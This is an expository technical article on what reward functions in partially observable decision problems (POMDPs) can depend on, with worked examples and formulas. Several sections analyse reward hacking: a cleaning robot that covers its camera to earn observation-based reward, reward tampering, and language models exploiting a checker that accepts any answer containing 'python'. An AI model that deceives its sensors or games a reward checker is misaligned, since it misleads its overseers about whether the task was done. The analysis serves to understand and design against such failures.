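# Reward over Observations, Hidden States or Belief States in Partially Observable Decision Problems

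## What can reward depend on when the state of the world is hidden?

A partially observable decision problem, or partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), is a mathematical model of an agent that chooses a series of actions while part of the world's state is hidden from it. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Computing the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, list robot navigation with noisy sensors, treatment planning under an uncertain diagnosis and spoken dialogue systems among its uses. Most versions of the model express the goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens at each step, and the agent's task is to collect as large a total as it can. The designer has little to decide about this function's input if the agent sees everything, but when part of the state is hidden, the input could be the sensor readings, the actual state,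 the agent's estimate of that state, or the full history of the agent's actions and observations. The literature contains all four, mostly under the same name.

### From visible states to hidden ones

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, the paper that did most to establish the model in artificial intelligence, begin with a robot that has to find its way around a large office building. If the robot always knew where it was, its problem would be a Markov decision process, or MDP, which has these parts:

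- a set of states S, each a complete description of the world for the purpose at hand (for the robot, its position and heading);
- a set of actions A;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), the immediate reward to expect from action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

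"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t. Discounting by γ keeps this endless sum finite, and one can also interpret 1 − γ as the chance at each step that the run ends there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In an MDP with an unlimited horizon, the best policy needs only the current state to choose an action.

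A POMDP keeps all of these parts, but the agent can no longer see the state. It receives observations instead, and the model gains an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, distinguishes two reasons the agent can be uncertain about the state. A sensor may be noisy, so that in a world with two states it might report the right one 80 per cent of the time. Or several states may produce the same reading, so that even a flawless sensor cannot tell them apart.

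Spaan borrows a small example that shows why an agent in this position needs memory. Two states look identical to the agent. In each state, one action moves the agent to the other state and earns +1, while the other leaves it in place and earns −1. The action that earns +1 in one state earns −1 in the other. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always repeats the same action earns +1 at most once and −1 at every step after that, for a total of at most −8. Choosing between the actions with equal probability at each step gives 0 on average. An agent that remembers its last action and alternates gets at least 8, compared with 10 for an agent that can see the state.

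### History and belief state

The most an agent can remember is its history, h, the whole sequence of its actions and observations so far. (Fijalkow and colleagues call this the "observable history" and use "history" for a sequence that also contains the hidden states.) Histories grow without limit, which makes them awkward to plan with, so they are usually compressed into a belief state, b. This is a probability distribution over hidden states, where b(s) is the probability that the world is now in state s.

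Suppose the agent holds belief b, takes action a and receives observation o. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each state s′:

b′(s′) = Pr(o | s′, a, b) · Pr(s′ | a, b) / Pr(o | a, b)

Each factor comes from the model. If one knows the new state and the action, the old belief has nothing to add about the sensor reading, so the first factor is simply O(s′, a, o). The second is the chance of arriving in s′ from wherever the agent might have been, which means summing T(s, a, s′) b(s) over all the states s. The denominator is the same for every s′ and only makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Hence

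b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

A procedure that carries out this update after every action and observation is a filter.

Kaelbling and colleagues use the example of a corridor of four squares. Square 3 is the goal and looks different from the other three, which look identical. The agent can move east or west. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent in the opposite direction. If an end wall blocks the move, the agent stays where it is. The agent is equally likely to start in any square except the goal, so its initial belief state is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333).

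Now the agent moves east. It can be in square 1 only if the move failed, from square 1 or from square 2, which gives 0.033 + 0.033 = 0.067. Square 2 gets 0.9 × 0.333 = 0.300 from a successful move out of square 1. Square 3 gets 0.300 from square 2 and 0.033 from a failed move out of square 4. Square 4 keeps 0.300 because the east wall stops the agent from moving further. The sensors then show no goal in view, which is impossible in square 3 and certain everywhere else, so the filter sets square 3's 0.333 to zero and divides the other probabilities by their sum, 0.667. The belief state becomes (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). After a second move east, again with no goal in view, it is (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736). Because moves can fail, the probability of square 4 would never reach 1, however many such steps the agent took.

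The agent can discard the history and keep only these numbers because two histories that lead to the same belief state also lead to the same predictions about every later state and observation, whatever the agent does next. The belief state is in this sense a sufficient statistic, and the best policy can depend on it alone. A single best guess would leave out information the agent needs. After the first move, squares 2 and 4 are equally likely, and an agent that recorded only "square 4" would have no reason to look for a landmark or ask the way.

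The filter needs the transition and observation functions, as Spaan points out, so an agent without a model of its world cannot run it. The argument also assumes that reward depends on the past only through the hidden state. If the designer rewards something the state does not record, such as whether the agent has ever moved west, two histories with the same belief state can require different rewards.

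### Four inputs

The candidates can now be written down:

- observation-based reward, r(o), from the current observation alone;
- state-based reward, R(s, a), from the hidden state and the action;
- belief-based reward, ρ(b, a), from the belief state and the action;
- history-based reward, r(h, a, o), from the history, the latest action and the observation that follows it.

Suppose the designer of the corridor agent wants it in square 4, at the east end. An observation-based reward cannot single out that square, because it has the same value there as in squares 1 and 2. A state-based reward can be 1 in square 4 and 0 elsewhere, whether or not the agent can tell where it is. A belief-based reward could be the probability of being in square 4, which is 0.450 after the first move and 0.736 after the second. It could also be 1 if that probability exceeds 0.7 and 0 otherwise, which gives 0 after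 the first move and 1 after the second. A history-based reward could be 1 whenever the last two moves were east and the goal stayed out of view. On the run above, that rule has a 26 per cent chance of giving a reward in the wrong square.

Each form has its users. Jin, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs*, choose r(o) and give their reason in a footnote: in most applications rewards are observable, so it is natural to make them a known function of the observation. The state-based form is the one in Kaelbling and colleagues' definition. They also derive a belief-based reward from it by averaging,

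ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a)

and a belief-based reward of this shape is linear. The threshold rule in the corridor is nonlinear, since no set of payments to individual squares has it as an average. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) makes room for such rules by extending the term "belief MDP" to any decision process over belief states. Averages also link states to histories. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) defines the reward of a history as the expected state reward given that history, and treats this as the reward function "from the agent's perspective".

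The full history of observations and actions is the most that a reward can depend on if it uses only the agent's own experience. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) start from a goal expressed as preferences over histories, including gambles between histories. If those preferences satisfy the four classical axioms of rational choice under risk (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), some utility function u represents them, and the change in u at each step can serve as a reward that may depend on everything that came before. For a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, they prove that a fifth condition is necessary and sufficient. Under this condition, placing the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

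Many ordinary goals violate the condition, such as "reach the goal square, but only after moving west". Reaching the goal square has no value if the agent hasn't moved west and positive value if it has, and no factor can turn a difference of zero into a positive one. The designer of such a goal has to enlarge the reward's input or ensure that the observation includes the relevant part of the agent's history.

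### Who computes the reward, and who sees it

Papers that define reward over the same input can still differ on who evaluates the reward function, what data the evaluation uses, and whether the agent ever learns the result.

When reward is a function r(o) of the observation, the agent can compute it itself. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) similarly computes reward from histories, as a function of actions and observations. This deliberately departs from the textbook setup, in which the environment supplies a special reward signal. For instance, an agent playing an arcade game can read the change in its score off the screen. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) also uses r(o), and adds that the agent observes the reward as well as receiving it.

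State-based reward leaves open whether the agent sees the reward and whether it uses the reward as evidence about the state. In *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025), the agent never sees the state but receives r(s, a) after each action, so something with access to the state, such as a simulator, must compute the reward. The agent could learn about the state from this reward. For example, the corridor agent could infer from a single reward of 1 that it had been in square 4. However, the paper defines history as containing only actions and observations, so its belief update does not use that evidence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) instead defines each percept as an observation and a reward, and includes both in the history. A problem can also define R(s, a) without showing the agent any reward, because a planner with a model of its world can still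 work out what reward to expect.

The agent and the reward function also do not have to share sensors. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) allow each its own observation of the state and assume that neither has full access to the state. For example, a warehouse robot might steer using a laser scanner while a ceiling camera supplies the data for its reward.

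Bowling and colleagues call a goal subjective if the agent can find the reward in its own observations or compute it from them, and objective if an outside observer supplies the reward. Abel and Ho (2026) claim in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that an agent exposed only to a stream of observations must have wants that concern steering what it observes. That seems right for subjective goals, but it does not apply to a goal that somebody else holds on the agent's behalf. Fijalkow and colleagues, for example, define the goal as a set of target states and ask how probable the agent can make it that the world enters one of them. Their definition does not require the agent to notice when this happens, although they also prove that one can always rebuild the problem so that arrival is visible, with the same best achievable probability.

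### Objective or training signal, intended or received

The word "reward" also covers two roles. A planner chooses actions by using its own model to predict how much reward each course of action would bring. Kaelbling and colleagues write about a planner that starts with a complete and correct model of the world and a reward function, and the problem is to compute the best behaviour. The reward function is part of that computation, so the agent doesn't need to receive any reward from outside.

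A trained policy is a rule for acting that has been shaped by the rewards the agent received. Lu and colleagues describe a simplified version of DQN, a well-known program that plays arcade games. It stores recent screens, actions and rewards and uses them to adjust the weights of a neural network. Here the reward function affects the agent only through the numbers it produces. If one function reads the screen and another reads the game's internal memory, but they return the same numbers throughout training, training produces the same policy. Everitt and colleagues expressly set aside the question of what an agent with that policy goes on to pursue. Some systems combine the two roles by learning a model from experience and then planning with it.

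Everitt and colleagues also distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the reward the agent receives. They call the second "observed reward", but "received reward" avoids confusion with reward computed from observations. A physical process produces the received reward, typically a program and the equipment that gathers its data, and sometimes a channel through which people revise the program. In their main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and the intended reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. In a partially observable variant, the agent sees only four tiles at a time, and the program counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. The intended reward is a function of the state, while the received reward is a function of an observation, so they match only as far as the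 view is complete and accurate.

| Input of the reward | What the agent needs | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Observation, r(o) | Sensors; a memory if it is to act well | A sensor reading that varies with what matters |
| Hidden state, R(s, a) | A model that links states to observations, or a source that delivers the reward | A description of the hidden states, and a way to measure them if the agent is to receive the reward |
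| Belief state, ρ(b, a) | A filter, and so a model of the world | Access to the belief state and knowledge of what each entry stands for |
| History, r(h, a, o) | A record of its actions and observations, or a summary that keeps what the reward uses | A rule that covers every sequence the agent might produce |

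## When do the three kinds of reward favour the same behaviour?

A planner compares policies by the total reward it expects from each. Two reward functions therefore favour the same behaviour if they rank all the available policies in the same order, even if one depends on a sensor reading and the other on the hidden state. The surest way to get the same ranking is for both to have the same expected value at every step, which a designer can often achieve by converting one kind of reward into another. Some conversions always work, but whether others do depends on the sensors, the agent's model or the actions available to the agent.

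### A room and a camera

Suppose a robot looks after a room that is clean with probability 0.5. A camera reports "clean" or "dirty" and is right 95 per cent of the time in either case. The robot has one step and three actions to choose from. *Clean* turns a dirty room into a clean one with probability 0.8 and leaves a clean room as it is. *Cover* puts a picture of a clean room over the lens, so the camera always reports "clean". *Wait* changes nothing.

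The designer wants a clean room and considers three rewards, each computed after the action. The observation-based reward is 1 if the camera's output is "clean" and 0 otherwise. The state-based reward is 1 if the room is clean and 0 otherwise. The linear belief-based reward is the probability, under the robot's belief state, that the room is clean.

If the robot chooses Clean, the room ends up clean with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90, which is the expected state-based reward. The camera reports "clean" with probability 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86. The belief-based reward depends on the filter's belief after the report. A report of "clean" raises the probability of a clean room to 0.855/0.86 = 0.994, and a report of "dirty" lowers it to 0.045/0.14 = 0.321. Weighting these two beliefs by the probabilities of the reports, 0.86 and 0.14, gives an expected belief-based reward of 0.855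 + 0.045 = 0.90.

If the robot chooses Cover, the camera will always report "clean", but the probability that the room is clean is still 0.5. The robot's model includes the effect of the picture, so the report gives the filter no evidence either way and the belief state stays at 0.5.

| Action | Observation-based reward | State-based reward | Linear belief-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
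| Cover | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wait | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The state-based and belief-based rewards agree on every action, and both favour Clean. The observation-based reward favours Cover, where the robot covers the lens. If Cover were unavailable, all three rewards would favour Clean over Wait.

### From observations to states

An observation-based reward always has a state-based counterpart with the same expected value. To find it, one averages the reward over the readings that each state can produce:

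R(s) = Σₒ O(o | s) r(o)

Here O(o | s) is the probability of reading o when the world is in state s. If the reading follows an action, the average also covers the states to which the action might lead:

R(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) O(s′, a, o) r(o), summed over all s′ and o

Thomas, Hutin and Buffet (2021), in *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning*, call this conversion trivial, and it needs no special assumption about the sensors. The resulting state-based reward may still differ from the one the designer intended. The robot's world has four states, because the room can be clean or dirty and the lens can be clear or covered by a picture. The camera reward has an expected value of 0.95 in a clean room with a clear lens, 0.05 in a dirty room with a clear lens, and 1 in either room with a covered lens. A robot that maximises the camera reward therefore also maximises a state-based reward that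 is highest when the lens is covered.

Equal expected values guarantee equal behaviour only if the agent has the same information in both cases. As in the corridor, a state-based reward can reveal the state if the agent sees it. The robot could stop cleaning after a single reward of 1, but it could never be certain from the camera alone that the room was clean. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, rule this out by defining reward as a function of the observation. The comparisons here likewise assume that the agent chooses its actions using only its past actions and observations.

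### From states back to observations

Going the other way, the designer has a state-based reward R and needs an observation-based reward r that satisfies

Σₒ O(o | s) r(o) = R(s) for every state s

This is a system of linear equations, with one equation for each state and one unknown for each possible reading. With the lens clear, the room gives two equations. Writing x for the reward when the camera reports "clean" and y for the reward when it reports "dirty",

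0.95x + 0.05y = 1 (clean room)
0.05x + 0.95y = 0 (dirty room)

The solution is x = 0.95/0.9 = 1.056 and y = −0.05/0.9 = −0.056. The expected reward is then 0.86 × 1.056 − 0.14 × 0.056 = 0.90 for Clean and 0.50 for Wait, the same as with the state-based reward. The designer has compensated for the camera's errors by setting the reward slightly above 1 for a good report and slightly below 0 for a bad one.

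Cover adds two more equations. With the lens covered, the camera reports "clean" in both rooms, so x would have to be 1 for the clean room and 0 for the dirty one. No observation-based reward can give the two states the different rewards the designer wants, because they produce the same readings. The correction for camera errors makes the problem slightly worse, since Cover now earns 1.056.

One can also describe the trouble as an action that changes the observation function. O(s′, a, o) allows for this because it depends on the action, and *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (2025) gives each action its own table of observation probabilities alongside a single reward r(o). The designer then has to find one r that solves the equations for every action. If an action's effect outlasts the step, as a picture on the lens does, the state has to record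 it. The observation function is then fixed again, but some states have become indistinguishable. Everitt and colleagues make a related point about a picture in front of a camera. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so its relation to the full state of the world hasn't changed, but the picture has changed how the readings relate to the features that matter for the task.

The equations can fail even when every state produces a different distribution of reports. Suppose a tank can be hot, warm or cold, and a sensor reports "high" with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 respectively, and "low" otherwise. Whatever reward the designer assigns to each report, the expected reward in the warm state is exactly halfway between the other two, because a tank that is equally likely to be hot or cold produces "high" with the same probability as a warm one. A designer who wants the tank warm therefore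 cannot give the warm state the highest expected reward.

Liu and colleagues prove the general version of this point. They arrange the observation probabilities in a matrix with a row for each reading and a column for each state, and call two mixtures of states disjoint if they have no state in common. The matrix has rank equal to the number of states if and only if every two disjoint mixtures produce different distributions of readings. They use this condition to show when an agent can learn a POMDP from a manageable number of samples, but it also determines whether *every* state-based reward has an observation-based counterpart. If it fails, only some rewards convert. In the tank example, these are the rewards for which the value of warm is halfway between the values of hot and cold.

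A longer sequence of readings can help. Suppose the tank's temperature holds steady for two steps and the sensor's errors are independent. The two readings then differ with probability 0.5 if the tank is warm and 0.18 if it is hot or cold. A simple history-based reward of 2.5625 when the readings differ and −0.5625 when they match has an expected value of exactly 1 in the warm state and 0 in the others. Liu and colleagues likewise extend their rank condition from single readings to sequences.

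Some hidden states remain indistinguishable however long the agent watches. In *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, Baisero and Amato (2021) study models that replace hidden states with the probabilities of future observations, given the actions the agent might take. They ask when a state-based reward can be converted into a linear function of those probabilities. For each sequence of actions and observations, they list the probability of seeing those observations from each hidden state if the agent takes those actions. The conversion works if and only if, for each action, the list of rewards across hidden states is a weighted sum of these probability lists. A reward based on predictions can always be converted into one based on states when the problem has a finite number of hidden states.

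Baisero and Amato checked 63 problems, most of them from a standard collection, and 8 fail the test. In one, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells. It earns 1 for picking up a load at one end and 1 for dropping it at the other. Its sensors show whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or in between, but not whether it is carrying a load. Carrying a load has no effect on any future observation, so the predictions are the same with and without one. The closest linear approximation to the original reward gives 0.5 at either end, loaded or not, so the best policy under it is to walk to one end and stay there. Scored with the original reward, this policy earned 0.6 on average, while random actions earned 1.2 and the policy planned with the original reward earned 4.5. A small average error in the reward would not have been reassuring here, because the approximation removes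 the only reason to move back and forth.

### Sensor errors that leave the order unchanged

The designer of the cleaning robot might not need an exact conversion. If Cover is unavailable, the original camera reward, 1 for "clean" and 0 for "dirty", has the expected value

0.05 + 0.9R(s)

where R(s) is the state-based reward. The errors add the same 0.05 in every state and shrink the difference between a clean and a dirty room by a tenth. Over a fixed number of steps, or an endless discounted run, every policy collects the same total from the constant. The two rewards therefore rank all policies alike.

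This argument holds only if the agent cannot control the length of the run. Suppose the robot can switch itself off, the room cannot be cleaned, and the electricity used in each further step reduces the reward by 0.03. Under the state-based reward, the robot loses 0.03 with every extra step, so it should switch off. Under the camera reward, false reports of "clean" add an average of 0.05 per step, so the robot gains a net 0.02 per step by staying on. The corrected values 1.056 and −0.056 remove this incentive, because the camera reward then averages zero in a dirty room.

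More generally, let p be the chance that the sensor reports success when there is none, and q the chance that it misses a real success. The expected observation-based reward is then p + (1 − p − q)R(s). Policies keep their order if p + q is below 1, all tie if it equals 1, and reverse their order if it is above 1. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) uses the same equation in a survey of language-model training, where R(s) is 1 for a correct answer and the sensor is a program or second model that marks answers right or wrong. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives what happens in training from the sign of 1 − p − q and tests it by adding random errors to the rewards of a model that learns to write Python code. As predicted, the model's accuracy rose when the sign was positive and fell when it was negative.

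Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, give a general form of the exact correction for agents that see the state but receive a reward with random errors. For a reward of 0 or 1, they replace a reported success by (1 − p)/(1 − p − q) and a reported failure by −p/(1 − p − q). They prove that Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the value of each action from experience, still converges to the best policy with these substitutes. However, the substitutes make the rewards more variable. With 5 per cent errors of each kind, they are the 1.056 and −0.056 found above, and Wang and colleagues' upper bound on the number of samples is 1.23 times what it would be without errors. With 40 per cent errors, the substitutes are 3 and −2, and the bound is 25 times as high as without errors. At 50 per cent, the reports carry no information about success and the equations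 have no solution.

This variability affects a trained policy but not a planner with a complete model, so two rewards with the same ranking can still give different results in training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the language model Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.02 per cent on a mathematics test after training with the reward flipped on 40 per cent of questions, compared with 75.85 per cent after training with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the flips reached 30 per cent, although 1 − p − q was still 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning.

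The formula also assumes that p and q stay the same whatever the agent does. Cover violates this assumption, and some checkers have a similar weakness. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". Training with this checker cut the model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent. In a further test in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the trigger worked only half the time, and the model no longer exploited it. Similarly, if the picture in the room stayed on the lens only half the time, Cover would earn 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.75, less than the 0.86 for Clean. Cover would earn more than Clean only if the picture stayed on more than 72 per cent of the time. An action that deceives the sensor thus changes the best policy only if it works often enough to earn more than doing the task.

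### From states to beliefs

The state-based and belief-based columns of the table match because the belief-based reward is an average of state rewards, ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a). Kaelbling and colleagues concede that this looks odd, as if the agent could earn reward "for merely believing that it is in good states". They answer that a filter built from a correct model of the world gives each state its true probability, so the belief-based reward is the true expected reward.

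The agent chooses its action from its history h, so once h is known, the action gives no further evidence about the current state. The expected state-based reward at that step is therefore Σₛ Pr(s | h) R(s, a). If the model is correct, b(s) equals Pr(s | h), so this sum equals ρ(b, a). Averaged over all the histories that a policy might produce, the state-based and belief-based rewards then have the same expected value at every step, and so the same expected total.

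The two rewards can differ on a single run. When the camera reports "clean" after the robot has cleaned, the belief-based reward is 0.994 whether the room is clean or dirty. The state-based reward is 1 if the room is clean and 0 if it is dirty, which happens in about 0.6 per cent of such cases. The two rewards are therefore equal on average.

The same reasoning explains why Cover earns no extra reward. With a correct model, the average of the robot's possible beliefs after a reading equals its belief before the reading. A better camera moves those beliefs towards 0 or 1 and a covered one leaves them unchanged, but neither changes the average. So the robot can raise its expected belief that the room is clean only by making a clean room more likely.

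All of this depends on the filter having a correct model. Suppose its model leaves out the picture and treats a covered lens as a clear one. After Cover, the filter would assign probability 0.95 to a clean room when the true probability was 0.5, and the robot would receive more reward for covering the lens than the 0.90 it could expect for cleaning. A planner given a correct model avoids this problem, but an agent that learns its model from experience may not.

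### Belief rewards without a state counterpart

Every state-based reward gives a linear belief-based reward, but a nonlinear belief-based reward has no equivalent reward on the original states. Thomas and colleagues give the example of an agent that monitors a museum and has to locate a visitor with a specified degree of certainty. Its reward is 1 if the largest probability in its belief state exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

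In the room example with a threshold of 0.9, this reward is 1 when the robot is certain that the room is clean or certain that it is dirty. A state-based reward that matched it would have to be 1 in both states, so its expected value would be 1 at every belief state, including the even split, where the threshold reward is 0. The same problem arises with entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and mutual information, the amount by which an observation is expected to reduce that spread. *Optimal Sensing via Multi-armed Bandit Relaxations in Mixed Observability Domains* (2016) points out that both are nonlinear in the belief state, so planning methods that rely on linear rewards do not apply to them.

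A reward on hidden states can't replace a reward for information, even if it also depends on the action. The designer might try rewarding the robot for looking at the camera, using R(s, look). Looking gives the robot no information if it already knows the state of the room, so this reward would have to be zero in both a clean room and a dirty one. Its expected value would then be zero under every belief, even though a robot that considers the two states equally likely has a lot to learn. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* shows that adding expected information gain to a linear reward makes it concave in the belief state, and notes that not every decision process over belief states has the same optimal policies as some POMDP.

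A designer can match more belief-based rewards with state-based ones by adding actions to the problem. Suppose the reward is the larger of the two probabilities in the robot's belief about the room, which is 0.5 at an even split and 1 when the robot is certain. The designer can instead ask the robot to guess whether the room is clean and give a reward of 1 for a correct guess. The robot's best guess is correct with that same larger probability, and the new reward depends only on the guess and the hidden state. Thomas and colleagues cite a general equivalence for belief-based rewards that are convex and made up of linear pieces. It does not cover the museum threshold or a reward for keeping an observer uncertain. Designers mostly use nonlinear rewards to encourage an agent to gather information, and often add them to an ordinary state-based reward, as *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent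 Utility for rho-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) does.

### From beliefs to histories

A belief-based reward, linear or nonlinear, can always become a history-based one. Given a starting belief and a model, the filter turns each history h into one belief state, b(h). The designer can therefore define the reward for a history as ρ(b(h), a), which has the same value at every step of every run. Everitt and colleagues put the point in terms of information: a belief state summarises the history and cannot contain more than the history does. The conversion works even if the filter's model is wrong, because a mistaken belief is still a function of the history. It does tie the reward to a particular filter, and a different model would turn the same ρ into a different rule over histories. (If the filter approximates the belief state by random sampling, as some planners do, the history would have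 to include the random draws as well.)

In the corridor with the load, the agent's history reveals whether it is carrying anything, but predictions of future readings do not. After the agent's first full trip, a rule that uses this history can give a reward of 1 each time the agent reaches one end, provided the last end it visited was the other one. The belief state contains the same information because the filter tracks the load.

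The converse fails for goals that depend on something the hidden state does not record, such as whether the corridor agent has ever moved west. The designer can fix this by adding the missing fact to the state. If the state includes the whole history, every history-based reward becomes a state-based one, and so does every nonlinear belief-based reward. But the number of states then grows with each step. With the robot's three actions and two readings, each history can continue in six ways, so after ten steps there are up to 60,466,176 histories to plan for.

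## When should an agent be rewarded for being certain?

The goal of some tasks is to find something out. A robot that has lost track of its position needs to work out where it is, and a surveillance system should locate people, whichever room they are in. In such tasks, the agent has no preference between states as long as it knows the current one, as Satsangi, Whiteson and Spaan (2015) explain in *An Analysis of Piecewise-Linear and Convex Value Functions for Active Perception POMDPs*. Someone else, such as a security guard, decides how to use the information, and the model does not include that person.

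A state-based reward already makes an agent gather information that improves a later choice. In Tiger, a standard test problem, a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other door gives 10. The agent can listen first, for a reward of −1, and hears the tiger on the correct side 85 per cent of the time. Opening a door at random has an expected reward of (10 − 100)/2 = −45. Listening once and then opening the door that seems safe gives 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 − 1 = −7.5. Listening therefore raises the expected reward by 37.5, although the designer attached no reward to knowledge. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* defines this gain in general as the difference in expected reward between the best policy and one planned as if the agent will never learn from future observations.

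Under a state-based reward, information is worth nothing when no later choice depends on it. A surveillance system that can only watch earns the same reward wherever it points its camera. In *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010) consider the objection that information is always a means to an end, so a well-defined problem would include the decision it serves. They reply that designers often separate the search for information from its use, for example when nobody knows what a patrol will find or how to react to it. Rewarding the agent for seeing its target would not always work instead, because an agent that has searched every hiding place but one knows where the target is without having seen it.

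### Rewards computed from uncertainty

Araya-López and colleagues' solution is the ρ-POMDP. It keeps the states, actions, observations and probabilities of an ordinary POMDP but replaces R(s, a) with a reward ρ(b, a) that can be any function of the belief state. Their main example uses entropy,

H(b) = −Σₛ b(s) log b(s)

which is 0 when one state has probability 1 and highest when all states are equally likely. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and its maximum for two states is ln 2 = 0.693 nats. The reward is negative entropy plus a constant, so it is 0 when the agent knows nothing and rises as the agent becomes more certain.

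The difficulty is computing a good policy. A planner needs the value function V(b), the highest expected total reward obtainable from belief state b, and there are infinitely many belief states. In an ordinary POMDP with a fixed number of steps, each plan has some expected total from each hidden state. Its expected total from b is the average of those numbers, weighted by b. One can therefore write each plan as a list α with one number for each state, and

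V(b) = max Σₛ b(s) α(s), taken over all the lists α

With two states, each list is a straight line on a graph of value against belief, and V is the upper edge of all the lines. V is therefore convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Solvers depend on this shape. They can store a finite number of lists and delete those that are never the highest, and a list found for one belief state gives a lower bound on the value of every other belief state.

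Araya-López and colleagues prove that V remains convex if ρ is convex, because adding rewards, averaging over observations and choosing the best action all preserve convexity. Negative entropy is convex, but its graph is curved, so no finite set of lists matches it exactly. Araya-López and colleagues therefore approximate it from below with tangents. For entropy in nats, the tangent at belief state b′ is the list of values ln b′(s), one for each state s. The slope of the entropy curve becomes infinite as a probability approaches 0, so the usual error bound does not apply. They prove a different bound that covers entropy, and show that over an infinite discounted run the total error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the one-step bound.

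Some useful rewards are not convex. For example, a home monitoring system might have to learn some facts while staying ignorant of private ones. Thomas and colleagues report that Fehr and colleagues extended the approach in 2018 to Lipschitz rewards, which have a limited slope and need not be convex. The value function for a finite number of steps then has a limited slope too, so its value at one belief state limits how much it can differ at nearby ones. The museum reward, which jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold of certainty, is neither convex nor Lipschitz.

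Thomas and colleagues avoid the problem by searching a tree of possible futures from the current belief state, which doesn't require ρ to have a particular shape. A common tree search for POMDPs simulates one hidden state at a time and averages the rewards. That works for a linear belief-based reward, which is itself an average over states, but it fails for entropy. If the search has visited a branch only once, the single simulated state there makes the agent look perfectly certain. Thomas and colleagues therefore send a small group of simulated states down each branch, weight each state by how likely it makes the observation, and pool the groups from repeated visits. Their proof that the estimates converge requires a continuous ρ, so the museum threshold needs their other algorithm, which computes exact belief states and requires only a bounded reward.

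The calculation can be slow because the time taken by common entropy estimates grows with the square of the number of simulated states, as Benchetrit, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces*. They reduce this time by orders of magnitude by updating the previous estimate when new simulated states arrive, instead of starting again.

### Rewards for correct guesses

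Spaan, Veiga and Lima proposed a different construction, the POMDP with information rewards, which Satsangi and colleagues analyse. It extends the idea of asking the cleaning robot to guess whether the room is clean. At every step, the agent takes an ordinary action and also guesses the hidden state. If a right guess earns a reward of 1, the best guess again earns max b(s) on average, and standard solvers work without changes.

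Satsangi and colleagues prove that each construction can be turned into the other. Given a ρ that is the highest of a finite set of lists, they create one guess for each list and make α(s) the reward for that guess in state s. Given a set of guesses, they do the reverse. Any rule for choosing the ordinary actions then has the same expected total in both problems. The proof needs three conditions:

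- ρ is convex and made of a finite number of linear pieces;
- the agent always makes the best guess for its current belief state;
- guesses affect neither the hidden state nor the observations, so the agent cannot use its reward to find out whether it was right.

Entropy meets the first condition only after the designer replaces it with tangents. For two states and tangents at probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, a right guess earns ln 0.7 = −0.36 and a wrong one earns ln 0.3 = −1.20. (Satsangi and colleagues print −1.12 for the second, apparently by mistake.) In their simulations, adding tangents brought performance closer to the best possible under true entropy, but four tangents per state did no better than three.

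They also compared guessing with a more obvious reward for surveillance, given whenever the selected camera has the person in view. In a simulation where the agent could use one of ten cameras at a time, the guessing agent located a single person slightly better, and its lead grew with the number of people. Once it had located somebody, it checked the neighbouring cells where that person might go next. The other agent kept looking at the person's most likely cell and took longer to find anyone who had left. The guessing agent also did better on recordings from 13 cameras in a shopping mall. The cameras' views overlapped, and the other agent earned nothing extra for working out exactly where a person in view was.

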